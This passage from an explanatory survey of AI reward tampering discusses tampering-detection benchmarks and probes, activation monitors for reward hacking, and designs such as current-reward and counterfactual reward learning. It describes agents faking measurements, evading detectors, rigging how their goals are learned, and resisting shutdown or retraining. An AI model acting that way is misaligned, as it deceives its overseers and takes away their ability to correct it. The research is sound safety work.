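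In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but the protector has already put in a rock that is just as hard. The protector has also rewritten the shine function so that it always returns a diamond's value, and the description so that it always mentions a diamond. All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, in which the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

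The data is split into a *trusted* set and an *untrusted* set. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set is larger and more varied, and includes fake positives, but a detection technique can use only its texts and measurements, not $y$. This split imitates the situation of a developer who first trains an AI to copy human demonstrations, which people understand, and then uses reinforcement learning, after which the AI's actions may be hard to follow.

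| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program | Shine, hardness and description | Whether the diamond is in the list |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to earn a profit | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Whether the money would really be there |
| Text properties | A passage and a list of editing rules | Whether the edited passage seems to contain joy, predictions and a film reference | Whether the condition of the last rule holds |
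| Function correctness | A programming problem, a function and its tests | The result of each test | Whether the function is correct |

The text properties dataset is the most contrived. If its condition holds, the last rule adds all three properties to the passage, but earlier rules can add similar things, which makes it look as if the last rule had added the properties. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the true labels, so both are a language model's predictions about an imaginary audit.

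Roger and colleagues labeled the stories by asking a capable model for the truth, so asking would solve some of these datasets. They doubt it would work once a model understood a situation better than people do. A model that has learned from human writing might then output what people would think, as the human simulator does.

### The detection techniques

Each technique starts from a language model. Most first train it to predict the measurements, including the faked ones, and then add a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at one point in the text, the probe computes

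$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ again gives a probability. The model itself stays fixed, so the probe can succeed only if the activations already contain the information.

Roger and colleagues use two simple baselines. One trains the whole model on the trusted set alone, in the hope that it learns to recognise the diamond and not just positive measurements. The other trains it to predict measurements on all the data, in the hope that it is less confident about fake positives. They compare these with five other techniques:

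- A *trusted probe* reads the measurement-predicting model but learns only from trusted examples.
- *Probing for evidence of tampering* separates trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements conflict. If one sensor reports a diamond and the other two do not, something has probably interfered, and a probe that recognises failed tampering may also recognise successful tampering.
- *Dirtiness probing* separates trusted positives from all untrusted positives, real and fake. It works only if the fake ones look stranger to the model than the real ones.
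- *Probing after concept erasure* (PACE) first removes from the activations whatever distinguishes positive from negative readings.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model on every individual measurement, but leaves out the untrusted positives when it trains the prediction that all measurements are positive. The model then has less reason to connect signs of tampering with that overall prediction.

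PACE takes the average activations of untrusted examples with all measurements positive, subtracts the average for the other untrusted examples, and scales the difference to a unit vector $n$. It then removes that direction from every example:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot n)\,n.$$

A new probe learns from these altered activations on the trusted examples. It can no longer use the most direct sign of a positive reading, so it may have to rely on information about the diamond.

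### Scores

The score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. To estimate an upper limit, Roger and colleagues train a probe with the true labels, which a developer would not have.

On the diamond data, with a 350-million-parameter model, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing scored 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89.

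| Dataset | Best technique | Against the simple baselines | Against the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Probing for evidence of tampering | Much better | Disputed within the paper |
| Generated stories | Probing for evidence of tampering | Better | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering | Clearly better | Not close |
| Function correctness | A simple baseline | No improvement | Large gap |

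For the diamond data, Roger and colleagues say in one place that four techniques come close to the ceiling and in another that none does.

A developer also has to decide how low a score must be to reject an example. On the diamond data, the scores formed two clusters, and Roger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each without using the true labels. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The method worked well here, but real data may not form such neat clusters.

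The other datasets show how detection can fail. On the stories, probes trained on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. On function correctness, the underlying model scored only 0.77 at predicting individual test results, compared with 0.97 for the vault's sensors. A model that predicts the measurements poorly has less latent knowledge for a probe to find.

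Even the high diamond scores may not come from the model's understanding of the programs. When Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords and other common words with random letters, the model still predicted the measurements almost as well, and the detection scores stayed similar. They infer that the models mostly find patterns that have little to do with knowledge of Python. The reasoning behind exclusion fine-tuning also doesn't seem to explain its score, because a version without half of the procedure scored 0.90.

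Probes also have a more general problem. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models' internals, warns that a probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

### Whether the fakes are tampering

Roger and colleagues define measurement tampering as deliberate interference with several measurements at once, so that a bad outcome looks good. They say the same act can also be specification gaming or reward tampering, depending on how the designers worded the reward. Faking a diamond is specification gaming if the reward is for the appearance of a diamond, since the fake exploits the wording, but it is reward tampering if the reward is for an actual diamond, since the fake corrupts the input to the reward program. One reviewer found these distinctions too unclear and asked how measurement tampering differs from specification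 gaming in general.

The function correctness dataset shows that this matters in practice. In one of its fake positives, a function meant to add two numbers returns twice the first number, and it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The tests are too weak, but nobody has interfered with them, so this case is closer to overfitting than to tampering. Probing for evidence of tampering does badly on this dataset because an honest but faulty function often passes some tests and fails others, so conflicting results are not a sign of interference.

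*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later work by the benchmark's makers, argues that tampering should be easier to detect than most supervision failures because it has two distinctive features. Failed attempts can leave conflicting measurements. When fake measurements do agree, they agree for a different reason from real ones, because something had to make them consistent. The makers acknowledge that they have no precise definition that would settle whether a given dataset has these features.

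A thief could also tamper with the cameras while the AI system keeps the diamond safe. A tampering detector should raise an alarm in this case, but a detector that checks for the diamond should not. In half of the generated vault programs, the diamond is likewise present but something would have faked at least one measurement anyway. Roger and colleagues left these programs out of the validation set because they argued that either kind of detector would remove the incentive to tamper. The scores therefore do not show whether the probes detect tampering or the presence of the diamond.

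The reviewer also doubted that developers could build several robust measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do. Roger and colleagues partly agree. Developers can check in many ways whether a power plant produces electricity, but people may be unable to judge the intermediate results of some research at all, and then even a perfect tampering detector would not help them.

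### What a detector learns

Developers would like to use a detector during training and lower the reward whenever it finds tampering. In the comments on the later essay, one reader objected that this rewards an AI for avoiding detection as well as for avoiding tampering, and that a clever enough AI would learn to avoid detection instead. Another argued that if people define tampering with many examples, the best remaining strategy will have most of the effects of tampering but fall outside the definition.

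A reply defended detectors that read the model's internals. On this view, people don't have to anticipate every kind of tampering, because the model represents "the rating is high because the report is false" differently from "the rating is high because the work is good". A fixed detector that found this difference would recognise new kinds.

Some evidence supports the reply. Roger and colleagues withheld a quarter of the more complicated code templates from training, and the probes did about as well on programs that used the withheld templates. But the same people wrote all the templates. Also, no agent was trying to get past the probes, which Roger and colleagues list as a limitation of their benchmark. When Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against a detector, the agent learned to evade it.

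Training against the best probe would also leave it with fewer examples to learn from, because it learns from conflicting measurements and an agent that loses reward for these will produce fewer. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the agent with a weaker penalty in an environment where tampering does less harm.

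The critics' argument is most convincing where there is no sharp line between tampering and good work. One commenter contrasted manipulating a user, which an AI can drift into gradually while trying to earn better ratings, with overwriting the reward value, which is a different kind of action. A detector probably has a better chance of finding a clear internal difference when the AI overwrites the reward.

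### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested reward-hacking detection on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, in which answers exploit the evaluation criteria. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart. The classifier gave each generated token a probability of hacking, and the monitor flagged an answer if the average over its tokens was at least 0.5.

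They then tested the monitor on versions it had not seen before, which were trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. They used GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers as the ground truth. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flagged, and 1 is perfect.

| Hacking examples in the training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
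|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are good, but they don't settle the dispute. The classifier learned to identify which version of the model the activations came from, not which answers were hacks, so it may partly be recognising traces of the training data. The mixtures contain smaller amounts of the same kind of hacking, so they don't test whether the monitor would detect a new kind. An answer can also flatter a grader without involving a false measurement.

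*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to the distinction between the two reporters. It trains separate probes for whether a model judges a solution correct, whether it predicts that the solution will pass a flawed evaluator, and whether it reasons about exploiting that evaluator. When a model represents a solution as wrong but likely to pass, its activations contain the information missing from the measurement. The probes read activations from before the model answers any questions about the solution, so they cannot simply recognise an exploit in the model's own output. But their labels come from the same model's later answers, so if those answers were false, a probe could learn to predict them.

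*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns a set of concepts, instead of just one, when two rules fit every training label. In the vault example, one concept might be "there is a diamond" and another "the sensors indicate a diamond". Somebody would still have to choose between them, though that may be easier than labelling examples that nobody understands.

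Detection therefore works reasonably well on small models when the false measurements resemble those the detector was trained on. None of these experiments tested a frontier model that was trying to hide a false measurement. Anthropic's monitor reads the internals of a frontier model, but it is designed to detect awareness of a grader, which a model can have even when every measurement is true.

### Two mechanisms, one reading

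All of these methods assume that a true reading and a false one leave different traces inside the model, and that an efficient program can tell them apart. Christiano has asked whether this is always so. It is easy when a program outputs 1 if either of two conditions holds, because anyone can check the conditions separately. A harder example comes from a test for prime numbers that goes back to Fermat. To test $n$, pick a smaller number $a$ and check whether

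$$a^n \equiv a \pmod{n},$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of $a$. For example, $2^{15}$ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every $a$ because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Numbers like this, called *Carmichael numbers*, pass for a different reason from primes, but the calculation doesn't show which reason applied.

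Suppose people know only this test and ask an AI to find a large prime with some further property. If the property is rare among primes and common among Carmichael numbers, the search will probably return a Carmichael number. A predictor could judge in an equally opaque way whether an action leads to a good video, and a search for actions that lead to good videos would then return tampering. If no efficient reporter could tell the difference, neither rewarding the reporter for honesty nor inspecting the model's internals would help.

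The Rabin–Miller test improves on Fermat's test by looking for extra square roots of 1. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 give 1 when squared, so finding another number that does proves that the modulus is not prime. For example, 67 gives 1 when squared modulo 561, because 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. But there is no obvious automatic way to get from Fermat's test to Rabin–Miller, and mathematicians knew Fermat's test for a long time before they found the better one. So even if an efficient way to detect tampering exists, the training that produced the predictor might not find it.

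Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently. Still, he saw only about a 20% chance that a general theorem of this kind is both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering.

A commenter replied that a predictor with this problem would have to be very strange, because a simulation of physics follows events step by step and so would contain the picture taped over the lens. Only a collection of specialised shortcuts, the commenter argued, could predict the false video without representing its cause. Christiano agreed that such a model would be bizarre and hoped that researchers could rule it out. The argument is persuasive for simulations, but a large neural network may well be closer to a collection of shortcuts.

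If people cannot tell the two mechanisms apart, Christiano suggests making the sensors robust enough that random actions almost never produce false readings. An AI system could then produce a false reading only by trying to, and people might be able to detect the attempt even if they could not detect the false reading itself.

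## Defining the objective by a fixed observer

Besides using a detector, which has to recognise each false report, designers can try to make false reports useless to the agent by scoring outcomes with a judge that the agent's actions cannot change. The judge might be the reward program as it is today, or the user as they would have been if the agent had left them alone. This corresponds to a rigidified definition of "green", under which grass stays green even if people's eyes change.

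### Rating future plans with today's reward function

In 2011 the AI researcher Daniel Dewey described *observation-utility* agents. A standard reinforcement learning agent predicts the reward it will receive and tries to maximize it. An observation-utility agent instead plans by applying its own utility function to the actions and observations that each plan would produce. The forum post *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains that the agent rates future plans with its current function and does not predict what the function will output later. It therefore gains nothing by overwriting the function.

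Everitt and Hutter study this idea under the name *current-reward-function optimization*. They trace it to earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. At time $k$, the standard agent maximises the expected value of the left-hand sum, and the new agent that of the right-hand sum:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_k).$$

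The two formulas differ in only one subscript. Under the left-hand formula, the recommendation service compares 6 points for articles with the 9 points its reader would later give clips, so it changes the reader's tastes. Under the right-hand formula, it compares the 6 points for articles with the 4 points the reader gives clips today, so it supplies articles.

This cuts the direct path from an altered reward function to the reward, but a longer path remains:

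$$A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^{(1)}_3.$$

Here $R^{(1)}_3$ is the reward at time 3 as today's function computes it. The agent's later self will act on whatever function it has by then, but today's function scores the results. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present function from being changed by anyone, including its designers. In the grid where the reward program wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

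Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later choices, even though a correction may change them. This agent doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. It may waste some work by pushing rocks into the goal area and later having to clear them out. It also does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidents.

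Shutdown is an extreme kind of correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent that gets no reward after switching off will not switch off while continuing is worth more. Keeping the reward function fixed does not remove this motive, because the current function also assigns value to the work the agent would leave undone.

Both designs assume that other parties cannot read the reward function. If they can, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both designs also assume that the function scores only states of the world, not its own later contents. An agent that takes later changes to the function into account may even tamper with it just to see how the user reacts, if it would learn something useful from the reaction.

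### A trained agent that checks what it learns

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a training method. The agent learns from stored experiences, each recording one action and its result. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It then uses the agent's current estimate of reward to score how each copy would behave. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the method discards the experience.

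In one task, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5 points. An ordinary agent learns to move the box down repeatedly. The new method predicts this change in behaviour, finds that it scores badly by current standards, and prevents the agent from learning from the bonus.

Let $\hat J$ be the estimated value of a copy's behaviour and $J^*$ its true value, and suppose that the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. If the method accepts an experience, the copy with it ($\pi^+$) scored at least as high as the copy without it ($\pi^0$), so

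$$J^*(\pi^+) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^+) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^0) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; J^*(\pi^0) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The bound covers one decision at a time, so small losses could still add up over a long training run.

Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the false one. It made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the robot tasks. It also needs exploit-free examples to start from. In the box task, an agent with no such examples behaved like an ordinary one, but after 300 steps of practice without the false bonus, every run avoided it. If the starting estimate already values an exploit, the method will preserve that mistake. It could also reject a correction by the designers, because a reward changed on purpose looks just as unexpected as a false one.

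### Learning from feedback the agent cannot steer

An agent that starts with a poor reward function should be able to plan to learn a better one. Dewey proposed *value learners*, which begin uncertain about their utility function and treat what they observe as evidence about it. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a sandwich-delivery drone that has to judge each action by the utility function it will have afterwards. This differs from the mistake that observation-utility agents avoid, because a value learner has a fixed rule for what counts as evidence. The rule is part of its reasoning, not a stored value that it can overwrite.

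The rule may still let the agent choose its evidence. Armstrong (2015) warns in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent's past values can affect its willingness to learn new ones and whether it manipulates the learning process. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points, and success as a doctor is worth 1.

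| What the parents would answer | Can the child steer the result? | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, either banker or doctor | No | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor with equal chances, independently of each other | Not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | Yes | Riggable |

In the bottom row, the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and it will do so even at a loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her and gets 9 points as a banker, even though asking the father would have been better whether the right career was banker or doctor.

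The case in the middle row can be dangerous even though each parent gives the child the same average goal. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a chess player that is assigned a side by coin toss and is supposed to win for that side. Before the toss, the player can reverse the rule so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. White and black are each still the rewarded side half the time, so the average is unchanged, but the player now earns reward by losing, which is much easier.

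Learning is *uninfluenceable* when the right reward function $R$ depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the agent's history $h$ serves only as evidence about which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions affect $h$, but they can't affect $P(R \mid \mu)$.

Everitt and Hutter describe one way to achieve this, *direct learning*. The agent learns what the user wants from the user's ratings, demonstrations or instructions, using a *likelihood*, which gives the probability of each piece of data for each thing the user might want. The agent cannot change what the user wanted, so its only remaining reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. That is usually welcome, but it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

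The weak point is the likelihood, which the designers have to write themselves because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot check the likelihood against experience. Suppose that the agent is 90% sure that the user wants rocks, and the user says "diamonds". If the designers assume that users state their wishes correctly nine times out of ten, the agent's confidence in rocks falls to 50%. If they assume that the message is equally probable whichever the user wants, the agent stays 90% sure and ignores a legitimate correction. If they assume that every message is reliable, the agent will accept even data that it has corrupted itself.

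### The judge as it would have been

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate another approach with a reward function written on paper and sealed in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that function. If it must maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. But if it must maximise the function that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging a message.

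The general version replaces "had nobody switched the agent on" with a fixed *safe policy*, such as going to the user and waiting. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have arrived at under that policy and maximises that function in the real world. To do this, it needs a causal model of what produces the user's feedback, and the same causes must operate in the real and the imagined case. The designers don't have to supply a likelihood, because the agent can learn how feedback works from experience.

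Armstrong and colleagues compared this *counterfactual* agent with a standard one in a small grid. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. It could visit either parent first, and the father was closer.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
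|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the middle row, the standard agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor". But its goal remained half banker and half doctor until it asked, so it took the money without asking. The bottom row is weaker evidence because Armstrong and colleagues defined the mother's answer as correct and gave the counterfactual agent a safe policy of visiting the mother, so some of that agent's advantage was built in.

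A counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. This could matter most when the agent causes a new kind of harm, because people would be objecting to something that would not have happened under the safe policy. Both counterfactual and direct learning can require a lot of computation.

Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly rig it. Designers therefore have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Everitt and Hutter suggest combining the methods, so that the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody would ever change the learning process. People could then step in if the process went wrong, and the agent would have no motive to stop or encourage them.

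### Approval for actions not taken

Approval-directed agents ask a person to judge each action, so they don't need a formula for good outcomes. Uesato and colleagues compare their decoupled version with an impractical one, in which the agent describes every action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting, so the action cannot corrupt its own score. In decoupled approval, the agent asks about one action while taking another. This gets a similar result without the wait, because an action doesn't affect the feedback on that same action.

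However, the supervisor has to judge what would have happened after actions nobody took. The method is also sensitive to details. An agent queries some actions more often than others, and when Uesato and colleagues left out a correction for this in one version, the share of episodes with tampering rose from 12% to 19%.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", likewise trains an agent to consider only the reward for its next action, so the agent has no reason to prepare for later tampering. The foresight comes from the overseer, whose approval takes the action's long-term effects into account. The approval does not depend on real outcomes, because that would bring reward hacking back. The overseer therefore has to recognise a good plan before seeing it work. *Stable Pointers to Value II* raises the same difficulty for approval-directed agents in general: how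 they could compete with agents that plan ahead, and why anyone should trust a learned model of human approval.

### Ideal observers

Some philosophers also define moral properties by a fixed observer, but an ideal one. On an *ideal observer theory*, an act is right if and only if such an observer would approve of it. The best-known version is Roderick Firth's, from 1952. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, Firth's observer is omniscient about non-moral facts, omnipercipient (able to imagine all those facts vividly), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth limits the omniscience to non-moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer had to know already which acts are right. Kawall stresses that on such theories acts are right because the observer would favour them, not because the observer detects a rightness they already had.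 This puts the theory on Euthyphro's side of the argument with Socrates.

Firth's observer can tell wax from fruit, so no fake apricot could deceive it. But nobody can consult this observer, so an AI agent would have to predict its reactions and could not check those predictions, just as a direct learner cannot check its likelihood. Using this observer would therefore replace the risk that the judge is deceived with the risk that the agent mispredicts the judge's reactions.

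David Lewis stays closer to actual people. In *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of a 1989 symposium paper, Lewis (2009) proposes that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Smith (1989) defended a dispositional theory of rightness at the same symposium and saw no conflict between the two theories, since a theory of rightness can partly derive from a theory of value. Lewis says the definition is only schematic. It leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

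### Whose responses, and from when

The last of those questions is difficult because people may never agree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this the problem of nonconvergence. If a value is whatever we would respond to in a certain way, it is unclear what to say when only some of us would. If we treat value as Cohen treats colour, a fountain might be a value for Jack and not for Jill, but an agent in charge of their local park still has to decide whether to build it. Somebody must decide whose responses count and how to weigh them, and fixing the observers by date does not help.

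Specifying which conditions are normal or ideal is no easier. Firth requires the observer to be "normal" in other respects. Unless the definition says by whose standards and at what time, it has the same weakness as the wall objective that referred to whoever has normal vision at the time. Designers could avoid the word by choosing their users, exactly as they are today, as the observers, but those users are sometimes tired, hurried or misinformed. Idealising them removes those faults, but idealised users are less like anyone the agent has observed, so its predictions about them are less reliable.

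People also disagree about whether the judge's values should be allowed to change. Fixing them now protects them from later manipulation, but it also prevents the judge from learning from later experience. Direct learning allows for new information, but it assumes that the user has wanted one thing all along and that the agent gradually finds out what. This assumption fits a customer who has not yet said which sandwich they want. It fits poorly when a reader of long articles comes to prefer clips, because the reader's preference has changed and the agent has not discovered an old one.

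The agent that ignores the effects of later corrections uses each day's reward function on that day, much as each generation of speakers might rigidify "green" to its own date. Values can then change, and the agent has no motive to cause or prevent the change. If its designers expect to make mistakes, this seems better than fixing one date permanently. But it does not protect the users' values from other influences or from unintended side effects of the agent's work.

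### Fooling a judge that cannot change

A fixed observer can still make mistakes. *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers an agent that uses a classifier trained to recognise successful bridge-building. The agent could fool the classifier by showing its own camera a video of a bridge being built. The designers can label such videos as failures, but they cannot anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

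When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check on new experiences and only froze the reward estimate, the agent matched training on the true reward in five of seven tasks, so a fixed judge is sometimes good enough. But in one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent's predicted return rose far above anything it could have earned, while its true performance collapsed. In the tomato garden, even the full method worked only with a predictive model that tracked the real plants and not the view from under the bucket.

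Turner argues that we should expect such failures whenever an agent's goal is a high evaluation. Suppose one part of a system proposes plans for making diamonds and a *grader* rates them. If the first part optimizes for high ratings, it searches for any plan that gets one, including plans that mislead the grader. The danger grows with the number of plans searched. If the grader wildly overrates one plan in a million, someone who compares ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting such a plan, but a search through ten million should find about ten and put them at the top.

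This does not require interfering with the grader. Turner gives the example of a grader defined by how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. An agent can't influence Einstein, who is dead, but it could still look for the plan that would most impress him for bad reasons. The same is true of the counterfactual user.

Turner would prefer an agent that wants the intended goal itself, and compares two imaginary children. One cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as hard work, so he gains by finding something that would fool her. The other cares about working hard. He also considers plans and picks the one that seems best, but his goal isn't a good rating. Turner admits that the second child could still be fooled, for instance by someone trying to deceive him, but this child isn't looking for ways to deceive himself.

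One commenter replied that this moves the problem to the agent's values. An agent that wants diamonds and runs vast factories will look for cheaper methods and have to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain, and it may end up making something its designers would not call a diamond. On this view, people have to get either the grader or the agent's values right, and a capable agent will exploit the difference if they don't. The commenter also thought graders had an advantage, because a grader can leave open whether diamonds or sapphires are better and give the highest rating to a plan that helps people decide, whereas training has to give an agent that acts on its own values a preference in advance.

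A defender of Turner's view answered that the two agents treat errors differently. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to be careful with its concept of a diamond, because a corrupted concept would lead it to produce fewer diamonds. An agent that wants high ratings has a reason to exploit any flaw in the grader that would raise them. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to make ratings the goal of an agent that searches widely. But it does not show that anyone can reliably train the alternative. The commenter still thought it unclear which design was better.

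The argument applies less to agents that seek approval for single actions, because they have fewer options to search. With ten possible moves at each step, an agent choosing one action has ten options, compared with $10^{20}$ for an agent choosing a twenty-step plan. Turner points out that this protection disappears if a single action can be three paragraphs of English, such as a chatbot's answer.

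The same exchange also produced a distinction that matters for current-reward-function optimization. A grader may have one part that predicts a plan's outcome and another that scores outcomes. An agent that aims for a high score for its plan benefits from an overly optimistic prediction, while an agent that aims for a high score for the actual outcome has a reason to correct the prediction. Everitt and Hutter's formula applies today's reward function to future states $S_t$, which fits the second aim, but a real planner has only its predictions of those states.

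## Defining the objective over world states

A judge that nobody can alter may still mistake wax fruit for real fruit. Designers could instead define the objective in terms of the fruit itself, just as the fifth wording for the white wall specified the reflectance of its surface. The agent would then gain nothing from a false report. But no agent has direct access to the world state, so in practice the objective has to refer to the agent's own best estimate of it.

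### Utility computed from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that an agent infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of the model instead of from the observations. People seem to do something similar. Hibbard describes caring about his dogs' happiness when he could neither see nor hear them, and judging it by his belief that they were resting in the kitchen.

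Write $h$ for the agent's history of actions and observations, $q$ for its model, and $z$ for a possible sequence of hidden states in that model. The utility of a history is an average over these sequences:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

In the apricot task, $u_q$ could be 1 when $z$ has an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise. Then $u(h)$ is the probability the agent assigns to the apricot being there.

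Suppose this probability is 10%, and the agent considers taping a picture of an apricot over its lens. The camera would then show an apricot whether or not there was one on the plate, so the frame would be no evidence and the probability would stay at 10%. Putting a real apricot on the plate would raise the probability to nearly 100%. The agent can tell these cases apart only because $h$ includes its actions. An agent that remembered the frames but not the taping would treat the picture as good evidence of a real apricot.

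In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch takes a new random setting every four steps, and the agent has to guess the setting one step ahead. It can watch the switch or replace what it sees with anything it chooses. If it watches, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. The table compares Hibbard's agent with one that earns utility whenever its guess matches what it sees.

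| What the guess has to match | Agent watches the switch | Agent fakes its view |
|---|---|---|
| The switch in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Whatever the agent sees | 0.875 | 1 |

Hibbard's agent has a reason to watch the switch only while watching gives it new information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, the agent would stop caring about further observations once its model was accurate. It would still gain nothing from faked observations.

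Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof. The proposal is also hard to apply in practice because designers cannot name a variable in a model the agent has not learned yet. They have to start with a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", perhaps with photographs and an address, and the agent has to match it to something in its model later. The description may match nothing, or several things. Chess is easier because designers can write the whole model themselves. In a world they knew nothing about, they could not write a description at all.

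### Reward computed from beliefs

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues turn Hibbard's idea into a reward function that takes the agent's *belief state* as its input. The belief state $B_t$ is the agent's internal summary of what its past actions and observations imply about the world:

$$R_t = R(B_t;\,\Theta^R).$$

An AI's beliefs about the world might be an explicit list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. Suppose a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination. If the reward depends on the GPS reading, the car stops driving. If the reward depends on the car's beliefs, the bug is useless, because the car still believes it has not moved.

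The belief state has to represent the parts of the world that the task depends on. An agent that learns to predict its observations has a reason to track a diamond only if some possible later observation depends on where the diamond is. The grid with fake diamonds meets this condition, because a fifth visit to the special tile clears the fakes from the lens and the camera then shows the real positions. A good predictor should therefore remember the real positions in the meantime. By the same reasoning, if no observation could ever distinguish a wax apricot from a real one, learning to predict would not lead the agent to represent the difference.

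The reward function also has to interpret the belief state correctly. A model might store 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1) and, after retraining, as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A reward function that misinterprets some belief states also gives the agent a reason to enter them. Researchers who try to extract the truth about the vault from a predictor's internals face a similar problem.

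An agent might also alter its own predictive model. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues find that an agent that accounts for such changes may have an incentive to preserve its present model, which could make it resist useful retraining. An agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its later choices has no incentive to preserve or change that model. Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

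The paper also mentions a simpler solution, in which a reward function with access to the full history gives reward only if the agent took one step up, walked right and stopped. This rules out tampering, but designers who knew the right actions in advance could just program them.

### Learning which state counts

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent that maximises reward with one that maximises a utility function over states. Here $B$ stands for the agent's probabilities, $a$ for an action, $s$ for the resulting state and $r$ for the reward:

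$$V_{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r, \qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s).$$

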